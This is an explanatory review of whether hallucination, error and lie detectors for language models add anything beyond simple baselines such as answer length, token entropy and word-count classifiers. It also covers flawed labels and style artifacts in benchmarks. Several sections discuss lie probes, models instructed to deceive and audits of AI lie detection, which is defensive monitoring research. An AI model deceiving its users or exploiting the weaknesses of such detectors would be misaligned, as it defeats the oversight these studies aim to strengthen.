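# Do Lie and Error Detectors for Language Models Add Anything Beyond Simple Baselines?

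## What these detectors do and what it means to add something

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text whether or not it is true. Researchers have proposed many detectors, which are methods that score a model's output or internal state for being wrong, dishonest or abnormal. A company might use the score to hold back a doubtful answer or pass it to a person for checking. Some warning signs, such as the model's own word probabilities or the length of the answer, take almost no extra work to obtain. Psychologists have asked since the 1950s whether new tests improve on simpler measures like these, and the same question applies to elaborate detectors. They use the term incremental validity for the improvement in prediction when a new measure is added to those already available.

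Suppose a buyer wants to flag wrong answers from a customer-service model, and a vendor offers a detector with an AUROC of 0.82. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, scores 0.80 on the same answers and takes almost no extra computation. The buyer has to work out how much the detector is worth when token entropy is already available.

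AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

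That calculation doesn't show which pairs each signal ordered correctly, and the buyer needs to know this to judge whether the detector adds anything. The detector may be little more than token entropy with some noise removed, so that both signals fail on the same answers. Using the two together would then give about 0.82, a gain of 0.02 over token entropy alone. Or the detector may respond to errors that leave token entropy low. If the two scores are unrelated among the right answers and also among the wrong ones, and all of them follow bell curves of equal width, combining them gives about 0.89. The vendor's figures are consistent with both possibilities, so the buyer also needs the score of the two signals combined.

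### Token entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the entropy of that distribution is

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it has little to go on, and the distribution may be nearly flat. To put invented numbers on this: 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of three others gives an entropy of about 0.17 (with natural logarithms), while 0.25 on each of four tokens gives 1.39. The flat case is where a false word is likely to slip in. For a whole sentence, Manakul and colleagues take either the average entropy over its tokens or the highest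 single value. Other researchers read it at one position only, such as the first word of the answer.

### Four kinds of detector

Methods that sample several answers use only the model's outputs. They ask the model the same question many times and are meant to detect made-up answers, on the premise that these vary from one attempt to the next. Error probes read the model's internal state and are meant to detect wrong answers. Lie probes also read the internal state, but are meant to detect statements the model makes while believing them to be false. Anomaly detectors compare an output or an internal state with a record of normal behaviour and are meant to detect departures from it, without needing examples of the bad behaviour.

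The best-known sampling method computes semantic entropy. Ordinary entropy treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so it can be high even when a model consistently gives the same answer in different words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by sampling ten answers and using a second language model to group those that mean the same. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, and the semantic entropy is −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over the groups. In a simpler variant, P(c) is the share of samples in group c.

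The semantic entropy paper gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, which sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D. If six of ten samples gave the first answer and four the second, the semantic entropy would be 0.67. Ten differently worded versions of "Paris" would give zero, but so would ten versions of the same wrong answer, so the method can't detect an error that the model makes consistently.

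Probes need more access because they use a model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so an answer of ten tokens produces 320 vectors. A probe is a small classifier trained on such vectors, usually by logistic regression. For a toy hidden state of two numbers, (0.5, −1.2), a probe might have weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. Its raw score is then (2 × 0.5) + (−1 × −1.2) − 1 = 1.2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.77 that the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues built an error probe as a comparison for their own method, training it on the final hidden state to predict whether the model had answered correctly. It did well on questions like those in its training data but poorly on others.

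Anomaly detectors vary more than the other groups. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes one that doesn't use hidden states. It estimates the normal distribution of token entropies from answers free of hallucination (fabricated content), then tests whether new answers depart from it. The simple baseline uses the same entropies but averages them. The paper argues that the shape of the distribution carries information that the average loses, so it already claims to add something to the baseline.

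### Errors and lies

An answer is an error if it doesn't match the facts, and a lie if it doesn't match what the speaker believes. Language models may not have beliefs in the full sense, but a workable stand-in is the answer a model gives when it is asked plainly and nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to deceive.

Suppose a model says Canberra is the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but says Sydney when instructed to mislead the user. The Sydney answer is both a lie and an error. A second model always answers Sydney because it has the fact wrong, which is an error but not a lie. A third model has the same mistaken belief but is instructed to mislead, and it answers Canberra. It has said something true that it does not believe, so a good lie probe should flag the answer and a good error probe should not.

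Farquhar and colleagues make a similar distinction. They try to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed might have changed them. They exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data were wrong, or where it "lies" in pursuit of a reward, since different mechanisms may need different remedies. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, an influential 2023 paper by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, is less careful with its wording, since its classifier, as Manakul and colleagues describe it, predicts the truthfulness of a sentence. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be useful, but it is not yet a lie detector, because a false sentence can be an honest mistake.

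### Incremental validity in psychology

Psychologists faced the buyer's problem with personality inventories and aptitude tests. A new test might predict a patient's diagnosis better than chance and still add nothing to what a clinic already knew from the patient's file. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) traces how the field responded. By the late 1950s, some testing specialists wanted new tests for personnel decisions to improve on the best assessment already available. In 1959, Paul Meehl asked that the improvement in prediction also lead to services that benefit the person assessed, such as more effective treatment. In 1963, Lee Sechrest proposed the concept of incremental validity, which requires a test for practical use to improve on the information an assessor collects anyway from a short case history, simple biographical data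 and a brief interview. Sechrest also suggested a harder standard, that the test should add something beyond simpler and cheaper tests.

For language models, the case file corresponds to the visible text of an answer, its length and its token entropy, and the new test corresponds to a probe or a sampling method.

Howard Garb's 1984 review, as Hunsley and Meyer summarise it, found that some personality and neuropsychological tests added to prediction in particular settings, but that giving assessors videotapes of interviews as well as transcripts added nothing. The videotape result may be relevant to detectors that use hidden states in the hope of learning more than the text of an answer reveals. Garb found only 32 studies that qualified for the review, and researchers had never checked whether many common tests had incremental validity. Lewis Goldberg later compared commercial personality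 inventories with free ones built to measure the same traits, and the early evidence showed no clear incremental validity for the commercial ones.

To assess incremental validity, researchers usually fit a regression in two steps. They first predict the outcome from the existing measures alone, then add the new test and see how much the prediction improves. This is a strict way to judge the new test, because it credits the existing measures with any predictive information they share with it. Hunsley and Meyer cite an example from hiring, by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Tests of general mental ability correlate at 0.51 with later job performance, where 1 is perfect prediction. Adding work-sample tests raises the correlation to 0.63, an increment of 0.12 for a firm that already uses ability tests. Schmidt and Hunter treated this as a 24% gain in usefulness, a step not all of their colleagues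 accept. For clinical tests, Hunsley and Meyer knew of no agreed guideline on how large an increment must be to matter.

### Three questions about one detector

We can ask whether a detector beats chance, whether it beats a simple baseline, and whether it adds anything to that baseline. The answers can differ, and a study of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models has figures for all three.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, compared two signals for detecting wrong answers to short factual questions. The first was semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the model's main answer. The second, used as the baseline, was the entropy of the first meaningful token in a single answer, which requires about one-eleventh of the generation compute. They tested both on three models and two question sets, with 1,000 questions per run. Semantic agreement averaged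 an AUROC of 0.793, far above chance, but first-token entropy averaged 0.820. Combining the two raised the average by 0.021 over first-token entropy alone, so semantic agreement seems to add a little information that comparing their separate scores would miss.

The signals' separate scores are a poor guide to how much combining them helps. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, first-token entropy scored 0.727 and semantic agreement 0.724, and combining them gained 0.045. For Llama-3.1-8B on the other question set, the scores were also close, at 0.887 and 0.874, but the gain was only 0.017. The correlation between the signals was 0.54 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. As expected, the second signal added less when the two were more strongly correlated. Gabriel and Wang report no confidence intervals for these gains, so the smallest gain they report (0.009) may not differ from zero.

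A weaker signal can help a stronger one because the two may fail on different answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) examined hallucinated answers for which every sample had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero and gave no warning. These made up between 39% and 99% of all hallucinations, depending on the dataset. On six of seven datasets, token uncertainty was still typically higher for these hallucinations than for sound answers with zero semantic entropy. Semantic entropy can also help when token entropy is misleading. If a model splits its probability between two phrasings of a correct answer, token entropy is high but semantic entropy is low. Neither signal helps when a model gives a wrong answer consistently and with high confidence.

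Beating chance is the weakest result of the three. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on two small models. On Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy scored 0.691 and a version of SelfCheckGPT, the sampling method of Manakul and colleagues, scored 0.723. A crude baseline that measures only word overlap scored 0.836. On Qwen2.5-3B, semantic entropy came first with 0.892, against 0.873 for word overlap. With only 200 questions per model, the study treats the baseline and the sampling methods as statistically tied on both models, which leaves open even the second question, whether a detector beats a simple baseline.

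A signal can also fail the first question and pass the third. Suppose long answers have higher token entropy only because there are more ways to phrase them, and they are no more likely to be wrong than short ones. Answer length alone then has an AUROC of 0.5, but entropy corrected for length predicts errors better than raw entropy does.

The remaining case, a detector that beats the baseline but adds nothing to it, is harder to produce than it may seem. A well-fitted model that combines the two can always give the baseline no weight, so a real lead should produce a real gain. When a lead produces no gain, it may have been luck. In Gabriel and Wang's tests, leads of 0.013 and 0.016 on 1,000 questions were not statistically significant, and the vendor's lead of 0.02 is not much larger. The other possibility is that the comparison used the baseline badly. For example, if a language model's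 very short and very long answers are both often wrong, ranking answers from short to long gives an AUROC near 0.5, and a detector that in effect measures distance from the typical length will easily beat it. That detector adds nothing once the baseline model can assign a higher risk of error to both extremes.

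## Choosing the cheap baselines

In the buyer's example, token entropy was the only alternative to the vendor's detector, but several other signals are as easy to obtain. If the buyer chooses a weak baseline, or fits a good one badly, the detector gets credit for information that a simple baseline could have provided. The table lists the common baselines, roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain.

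| Baseline | Access needed | Extra model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Answer text | None |
| Word-count classifier | Text and labelled examples | None |
| Facts about the question | Question text, sometimes the benchmark's own records | None |
| Log-probability, perplexity, token entropy | Token probabilities | None, if they come with the answer |
| Stated confidence | A further question to the model | One |
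| Overlap between sampled answers | Repeated queries | About ten |
| Another language model as judge | Text and a second model | One, to the second model |

### How each baseline works

Answer length is a count of words or tokens. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) found in *HALT* that length had an AUROC of only 0.56 across a broad collection of hallucination datasets. On some benchmarks, though, length alone rivals published detectors.

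Word-count classifiers usually start from TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. Each word in a text gets the weight tf × log(N/df), where tf is how often the word occurs in that text, N is the number of texts and df is the number that contain the word. If a word occurs twice in one answer and appears in 10 of 1,000 answers, its weight is 2 × log(100), or about 9.2. A word that appears in every answer gets zero. Logistic regression then learns which words go with wrong answers. The classifier should get the same text as the detector, so if a probe's hidden states come from the question and the answer, the word counts should cover both.

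A simple baseline for predicting a model's errors can use facts about the question, such as its length, its topic, any year it mentions and the number of reasoning steps it needs. These facts help when the errors cluster on hard questions. If the model's training data is public, the baseline can also use how often the question's key phrases occur in that data. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) combined these counts with log-probability in a small decision tree. Detection accuracy on trivia questions rose from 0.773 to 0.781, a gain smaller than the variation between random seeds.

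The mean log-probability of an answer with T tokens is (1/T) Σ log p(yₜ), where p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at step t. Perplexity is exp(−mean log-probability), so it ranks answers in the reverse order, and a paper that lists both has tested only one baseline. The sum without the division by T mixes confidence with length. Token entropy is a different signal because it also depends on the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write.

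Averaging token entropy over an answer can hide the signal from the few tokens where it is useful. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) used answers in which annotators had marked the hallucinated words. Entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from non-hallucinated tokens with an AUROC near 0.8, but for later tokens in the passage the AUROC was barely above 0.5. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so most of the values in the average are close to noise. A careful baseline would therefore include the extreme values as well as the mean.

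A researcher can get a stated confidence by asking the model for a number from 0 to 100. This was the weakest of the six signals Gabriel and Wang compared, with an average AUROC of 0.700. In a variant called P(True), the researcher asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the probability it gives to "True". Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested P(True) on Llama-3.3-70B in *PARALLAX*. P(True) scored 0.68 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.60 on HaluBench, which covers several domains.

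The simplest overlap measure is the share of sampled answers that match the main answer word for word. In Gabriel and Wang's tests on short factual answers, it averaged 0.791, against 0.793 for semantic agreement, which needs a second model to compare meanings. Exact matches are rare among longer answers, so the proportion of shared words is a better choice for those.

The last baseline is another language model that judges the text, either from a prompt or after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Results can depend heavily on which model is the judge. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) predicted whether a small reasoning model would answer logic questions correctly, using the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. A probe on the hidden states scored 0.758. Two fine-tuned models were given only the text, and DeBERTa scored 0.770 while Qwen scored 0.552.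 If Qwen had been the only judge, the hidden states would have seemed to contain a lot of information that the text lacked. DeBERTa was not reliable either. Its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, so it seems wise to try more than one judge.

### Fitting the baseline as carefully as the detector

A trained probe has learned from labelled examples which patterns go with errors in the dataset it was trained on, while a raw entropy score uses no labels. This gives the probe an advantage that has nothing to do with hidden states.

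Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on HaluBench show roughly how large this advantage can be. Raw mean log-probability scored 0.56 and a hidden-state probe 0.91. A logistic classifier trained on simple statistics of the same log-probabilities, such as their mean, minimum and variance, scored 0.76, which removes more than half of the probe's 0.35 lead. The classifier had more inputs than the raw average as well as labels, so training may not explain all of the improvement. Training also cannot help when the log-probabilities carry no signal. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents, the raw and fitted versions both scored 0.52.

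Shapiro and colleagues found a larger effect with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over hallucinated and sound answers. They tested three baselines that use token probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity with a tuned threshold scored 0.34, logistic regression on summary statistics scored 0.43, and a small neural network trained on the whole sequence of log-probabilities scored 0.67. A probe that scored 0.50 would easily beat perplexity but fall well short of the neural network.

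Many published studies compare a trained detector with untrained scores. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that trained probes beat the best sampling-based score by at least 0.367 AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with a median lead of 0.453. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the best sampling-based score must have been about 0.55 or lower in half of those combinations. A lead over scores so close to chance is poor evidence that hidden states hold something a trained text classifier would miss.

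A baseline should get the same tuning as the probe, as well as the same labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used a probe to predict a safety classifier's mistakes, and gave a TF-IDF baseline the same targets, data splits, random seeds and calibration. The probe caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items the classifier had missed. The baseline caught between 7% and 56%, and trailed by at least 21.6 points in all six comparisons. This is good evidence for the probe, although the study tuned the penalty on large weights for the probe and left it at a default for the baseline. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several word-count classifiers as baselines and reported the best one, which still did significantly worse than the probe.

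*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) compares its probe with a problem-length baseline calibrated the same way, so that only the input differs. The probe's accuracy was 0.12 higher, but with 34 test cases the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.02 to 0.26.

Searching for the best layer can also favour a probe. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a probe at each of 29 layers and compared the best one with the best of four baselines. The highest of 29 noisy scores tends to beat the highest of four even when there is no signal, and Kazei warns that leads of no more than a couple of points may reflect this.

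### Using the strongest baseline, or several

Kazei's probes predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer a factual question correctly, before the model had written anything. The probe was right 82.4% of the time, 12.4 points more than always predicting failure, which was right 70.0% of the time. It beat a TF-IDF classifier on the question by 5.7 points, and a classifier that used the question's wording features, topic and expected difficulty by 2.4 points, which is within the variation between test folds. On obscure questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points behind the best baseline. Results differed for other models. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, a probe on Llama-3.2-3B beat the strongest baseline by 24.9 points. Kazei describes these leads as what the hidden state adds, but they are differences between the scores of separate classifiers, so they don't measure how much the hidden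 state would add to a baseline.

Comparing a detector with only the strongest single baseline can be too lenient. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Kirin found an AUROC of 0.687 for length features, 0.569 for token confidence, and 0.731 for the two together. Hidden states scored 0.745, which is 0.058 above length features but only 0.014 above the combined baseline. Adding hidden states to the combined baseline still raised AUROC by 0.066 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.112), so here the detector added information beyond both baselines.

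On Kirin's synthetic logic questions, the increment from hidden states depended on the baseline. On 599 questions, hidden states from just before the final answer added 0.095 (0.012 to 0.177) to a baseline of length and token confidence. When Kirin added two measures of difficulty to the baseline, prompt length and the number of steps in the proof, the increment fell to 0.032 (−0.031 to 0.098). This result is unresolved, meaning that the interval includes both no increment and one large enough to matter. On an earlier set of 680 questions, the same check left an increment of 0.106, so difficulty doesn't always explain the gain. Question features also mattered early in the reasoning, where adding six of them to the baseline cut the increment from 0.153 to 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) on a further 1,164 questions.

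One of those six features identified the correct answer option. It is appropriate for testing what the probe has learned, but users won't have this information for a new question, so a buyer should leave it out of the baseline.

### Cheap for whom?

A developer with the model's weights gets hidden states as a by-product of generating an answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu timed a single-layer probe at 111 milliseconds per prompt and their log-probability classifier at 2 milliseconds, while SelfCheckGPT needed ten more runs of the model. For this developer, a trained probe takes little enough computation to serve as a baseline, and a sampling method should have to improve on it.

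An outside auditor may have to negotiate for access and may have few labelled examples. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures how both constraints affect lie detection. With 100 labelled transcripts, audits without hidden states reached an AUROC of about 0.73, and adding one hidden layer raised this to about 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts, the figures were 0.90 and 0.98. The hidden layer's apparent benefit therefore falls from about 0.19 to 0.08 as the auditor gets more data, mostly because the baseline improves. A study with few labels can make text look less informative than it is. These tests used the same types of lie for training and testing, which probably inflates every method's score.

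API users get a model's text and sometimes its token probabilities. *From Tokens to Semantics* requested the five most likely tokens at each step, but GPT-5.4 returned only one. One token is enough for a log-probability but doesn't show how the model distributed the rest of the probability. Shapiro and colleagues found that the top token covers 57–65% of the probability on average and the top 20 cover at least 95%. With one token instead of 20, their detector's macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.593. If the API returns no probabilities, users can measure the model's uncertainty only by asking for its confidence or paying for repeated samples.

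### SURFACE6, a baseline of six text features

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built a baseline called SURFACE6 that uses only the form of the answer. Its six features are the number of negations, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the proportion of distinct words. They tested it on the binary version of TruthfulQA, which gives one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. Logistic regression on these features reached an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9% in cross-validation that kept both answers to a question in the same fold.

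When features were removed one at a time, AUROC fell to 0.641 without the negation count and to 0.690 without average word length. Removing any of the other four changed it by less than 0.01. Some of those four may still be useful, because features can contain overlapping information. Removing the whole negation group lowered AUROC to 0.592, compared with 0.641 for removing the count alone.

Negation predicts truth here because the questions are about misconceptions, and the correct answer is often a denial. This pattern doesn't hold elsewhere. The researchers had a language model write answer pairs for 131 new questions, with the false answers written in the style of true ones, and SURFACE6 got every pair wrong.

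Hidden-state probes can learn the same patterns. A classifier trained on Llama-3.2-3B's representations of the TruthfulQA answers was right on only 26.7% of the reversed pairs, where guessing would give 50%. So a TruthfulQA score is hard to interpret without a baseline like SURFACE6. On a slightly different version of the benchmark, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's single-layer probe scored between 0.634 and 0.874 across 12 models, and scored below SURFACE6's 0.715 on nine of them.

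Namjoo and colleagues also used SURFACE6 to clean the benchmark. They scored each question pair by

b = Σ |β| × |Δz|,

where β is the classifier's weight on a feature and Δz is the standardised difference in that feature between the correct and incorrect answers. The sum covers only features whose difference runs the same way as in the benchmark as a whole. They removed the highest-scoring pair, refitted the classifier and repeated this until AUROC was no higher than 0.53. Then they put back any pairs that didn't push it over the limit.

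The cleaned set, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 476 pairs, and SURFACE6 scores 0.528 on it. TruthfulQA-476 ranks 14 language models much as the full benchmark does, with a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. The Llama classifier's accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to 45.0% after training on the cleaned set, but a similar classifier on Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't improve. The cleaning targets only the six features in SURFACE6, so other cues may remain. A study that uses TruthfulQA-476 therefore still needs a word-count baseline.

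### A minimum set for each kind of detector

Methods that sample several answers need to be compared with at least answer length, token entropy and word overlap between the same samples. Token entropy can be computed from one answer, so this comparison shows whether sampling more answers helped. Word overlap uses the same samples as the method being tested, so the comparison shows how much it helps to compare the answers' meanings instead of just their words.

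The minimum baselines for an error probe are a fitted set of token-probability features, facts about the question, and a text classifier given the same question and answer. The question facts are needed because a probe can succeed by recognising hard questions, as Kirin's results suggest, and the text classifier is needed because a probe can also succeed by picking up on wording.

Lie probes should be compared with a word-count classifier and a fine-tuned language model, both trained on the same transcripts as the probe, because a model told to deceive may write differently enough for the text alone to reveal it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the reply text alone gave AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the language model. If the probe's hidden states cover the instruction to lie, the input to the text baselines should include it too. A summary of token probabilities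 is also worth including, but it may be weak alone, since a model can assign high probability to the words of a lie.

Anomaly detectors learn only from normal examples, so a baseline trained on labelled bad behaviour would have an unfair advantage. Their baselines should measure how far a text departs from the same normal data in length, word frequencies and perplexity. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), which tests whether a model relied on memory instead of a retrieved document, includes two more measures that would also suit: the average log-probability of the least likely 10% or 20% of tokens, and perplexity relative to how much the text compresses. The first can catch a few strange tokens in an otherwise ordinary text, and the second corrects for text that is predictable only because it is repetitive.

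## Checking the labels and the test data

Any test of a detector needs labels that record which answers are wrong. If the labels are often mistaken, or if the wrong answers in the dataset differ in style from the right ones, a study can credit the detector with a false improvement over the baselines or miss a real one. Later statistical steps can't reliably correct this, so researchers should check the labels and the data before they fit any model.

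### Labels based on word overlap

Human grading is slow, so many studies label answers automatically by comparing each one with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, one of a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin designed in 2004 for grading summaries. It is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has m words, the precision P is m divided by the number of words in the answer, and the recall R is m divided by the number of words in the reference. The score is 2PR/(P + R), and answers that score below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, count as hallucinations.

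*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) gives examples of answers mislabelled by word overlap with the reference. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave the publication date, 1813. The reference was just "1813", so precision was 1/12, recall was 1 and the score was 0.15. With a threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

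With a one-word reference, a correct answer of L words scores 2/(L + 1), which falls below 0.3 once the answer reaches six words. The label therefore depends partly on the answer's length, so any detector that responds to length can predict it.

To see how this affects an increment, suppose 50 of 100 answers are right and 50 are wrong, and half of each group are long. Length is unrelated to truth here, so its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the labelling method marks every long answer wrong but labels the short ones correctly. It labels 25 answers as right and 75 as wrong, and 50 of those 75 are long. Counting ties as half, length has an AUROC of 0.83 against these labels. A perfect detector of false answers also scores 0.83, because 25 of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and combining it with length gives 1.

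In this example, adding length to the detector appears to raise AUROC by 0.17, even though the detector was already perfect. The inaccurate labels also hide most of what the detector adds to length. With accurate labels, adding the detector to length would raise AUROC from 0.5 to 1, but here it raises AUROC only from 0.83 to 1.

Label errors do less damage when they are unrelated to the detector's score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for this case. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are independent of the score once we know whether an answer is right, the formula simplifies to

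measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.71. A true gain of 0.05, from 0.80 to 0.85, would be measured as 0.035, which is harder to detect but doesn't change which detector ranks higher. When the label errors and the score both depend on the same factor, such as length, the errors can raise or lower each detector's measured AUROC by a different amount and so change the ranking.

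Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on four datasets and four models, using seven methods of labelling answers as correct or incorrect. Answer length was competitive with the detectors when the labels came from word overlap or from the similarity of text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), but it came last when the labels came from language models that compared each answer with the reference answer. Those labels agreed best with human graders on a sample of 450 answers.

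### What happened when the labels changed

Janiak and colleagues ran a similar comparison on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (reading comprehension). They labelled each answer once with ROUGE-L, at a threshold of 0.3, and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. For Mistral on NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt, 7.8% of the answers were correct according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge.

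Three people then graded 200 of Mistral's answers. ROUGE's agreement with them was 0.142 and the judge's was 0.723, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The published precision and recall fit a sample of 70 wrong and 130 right answers, in which each method caught 67 of the wrong ones. ROUGE also marked 100 right answers as wrong, while the judge marked 24. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample.

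The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the three question sets, again with no example answers in the prompt. The EigenScore detector measures how much the hidden states vary across several sampled answers.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
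| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length of one answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

The length of a single answer beat every detector in the study on both models when the labels came from ROUGE, but it fell below semantic entropy and EigenScore when they came from the judge. EigenScore did better than semantic entropy with ROUGE labels and worse with the judge's. If the judge's labels are more accurate, a researcher who used only ROUGE would have chosen the worse of these two detectors.

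Perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open fell the most of any detector, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31% from the original score. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the fall by the new, lower score. On Llama, the scores for both perplexity and semantic entropy rose slightly.

In a separate experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences within Mistral's answers, which makes them longer without adding information. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

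Length predicted the judge's labels better when the prompt included five example questions with short answers. The mean length of ten answers then scored 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.747 and 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. The standard deviation of length reached 0.751 on Llama but only 0.610 on Mistral. Simple length scores can therefore rival EigenScore and come close to semantic entropy, although the mean and standard deviation require ten sampled answers, which takes more compute than counting the words in one.

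Janiak and colleagues didn't combine length with semantic entropy or EigenScore, so the study doesn't show what either detector adds to length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63, so EigenScore is more likely to be redundant.

### Labels from a language model

A judge is usually a better source of labels than ROUGE, but its errors can also favour some detectors over others. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured this on TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers based on supplied documents. People had labelled whether the documents supported each answer. A language model that made the same judgement without a reference answer matched the human labels 74.9% of the time.

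The study then scored several detectors against both sets of labels using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. One detector, itself a language model prompted with three worked examples, scored 0.692 against the human labels and 0.929 against the judge's, presumably because the detector and the judge made many of the same mistakes. A fine-tuned classifier's scores differed less, at 0.663 against the human labels and 0.708 against the judge's.

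Using a language model to write the labels can distort measurements of what a detector adds beyond the baselines, because a language-model judge is also one of the standard baselines. If a similar model writes the labels, that baseline will look nearly perfect and a probe will seem to add little. If the detector uses a language model and the baseline doesn't, the detector can seem to add more than it does. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model in the detector and to write the labels, and they recommend checking any judge against human graders before using it on a new task.

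Another problem is that Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. These refusals made up about 27% of the answers the study counted as hallucinated. A detector can correctly flag them by recognising phrases such as "I don't have enough information", but a company that wants to catch false statements doesn't need a detector for that.

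### Wrong answers written for the test

Accurate labels aren't enough if the right and wrong answers come from different sources. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions and their right answers from an existing dataset, HotpotQA. They instructed ChatGPT to write two plausible but wrong answers to each question, then had it choose the more convincing one. A classifier can do well on this data by learning how ChatGPT writes when told to be wrong. Length is one possible clue, since Janiak and colleagues found that the hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer.

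Li and colleagues showed ChatGPT either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random, and asked whether it contained a hallucination. ChatGPT was correct only 62.6% of the time. But when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on HaluEval's text, it reached an F1 of 0.996. A model that small is unlikely to have become a near-perfect fact-checker, so it had probably learned the difference in style between right and wrong answers.

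The same kind of classifier did much worse on errors that models had made naturally. Its F1 was 0.671 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. The RAGTruth answers came from six language models and were labeled by people. Other differences between the datasets explain part of the gap. HaluEval has about 20 times as many examples as that part of RAGTruth, and hallucinations make up half of HaluEval but only 29% of RAGTruth, which affects F1. The number of training examples can't explain the whole gap, because a prompted judge with no training also fell from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth.

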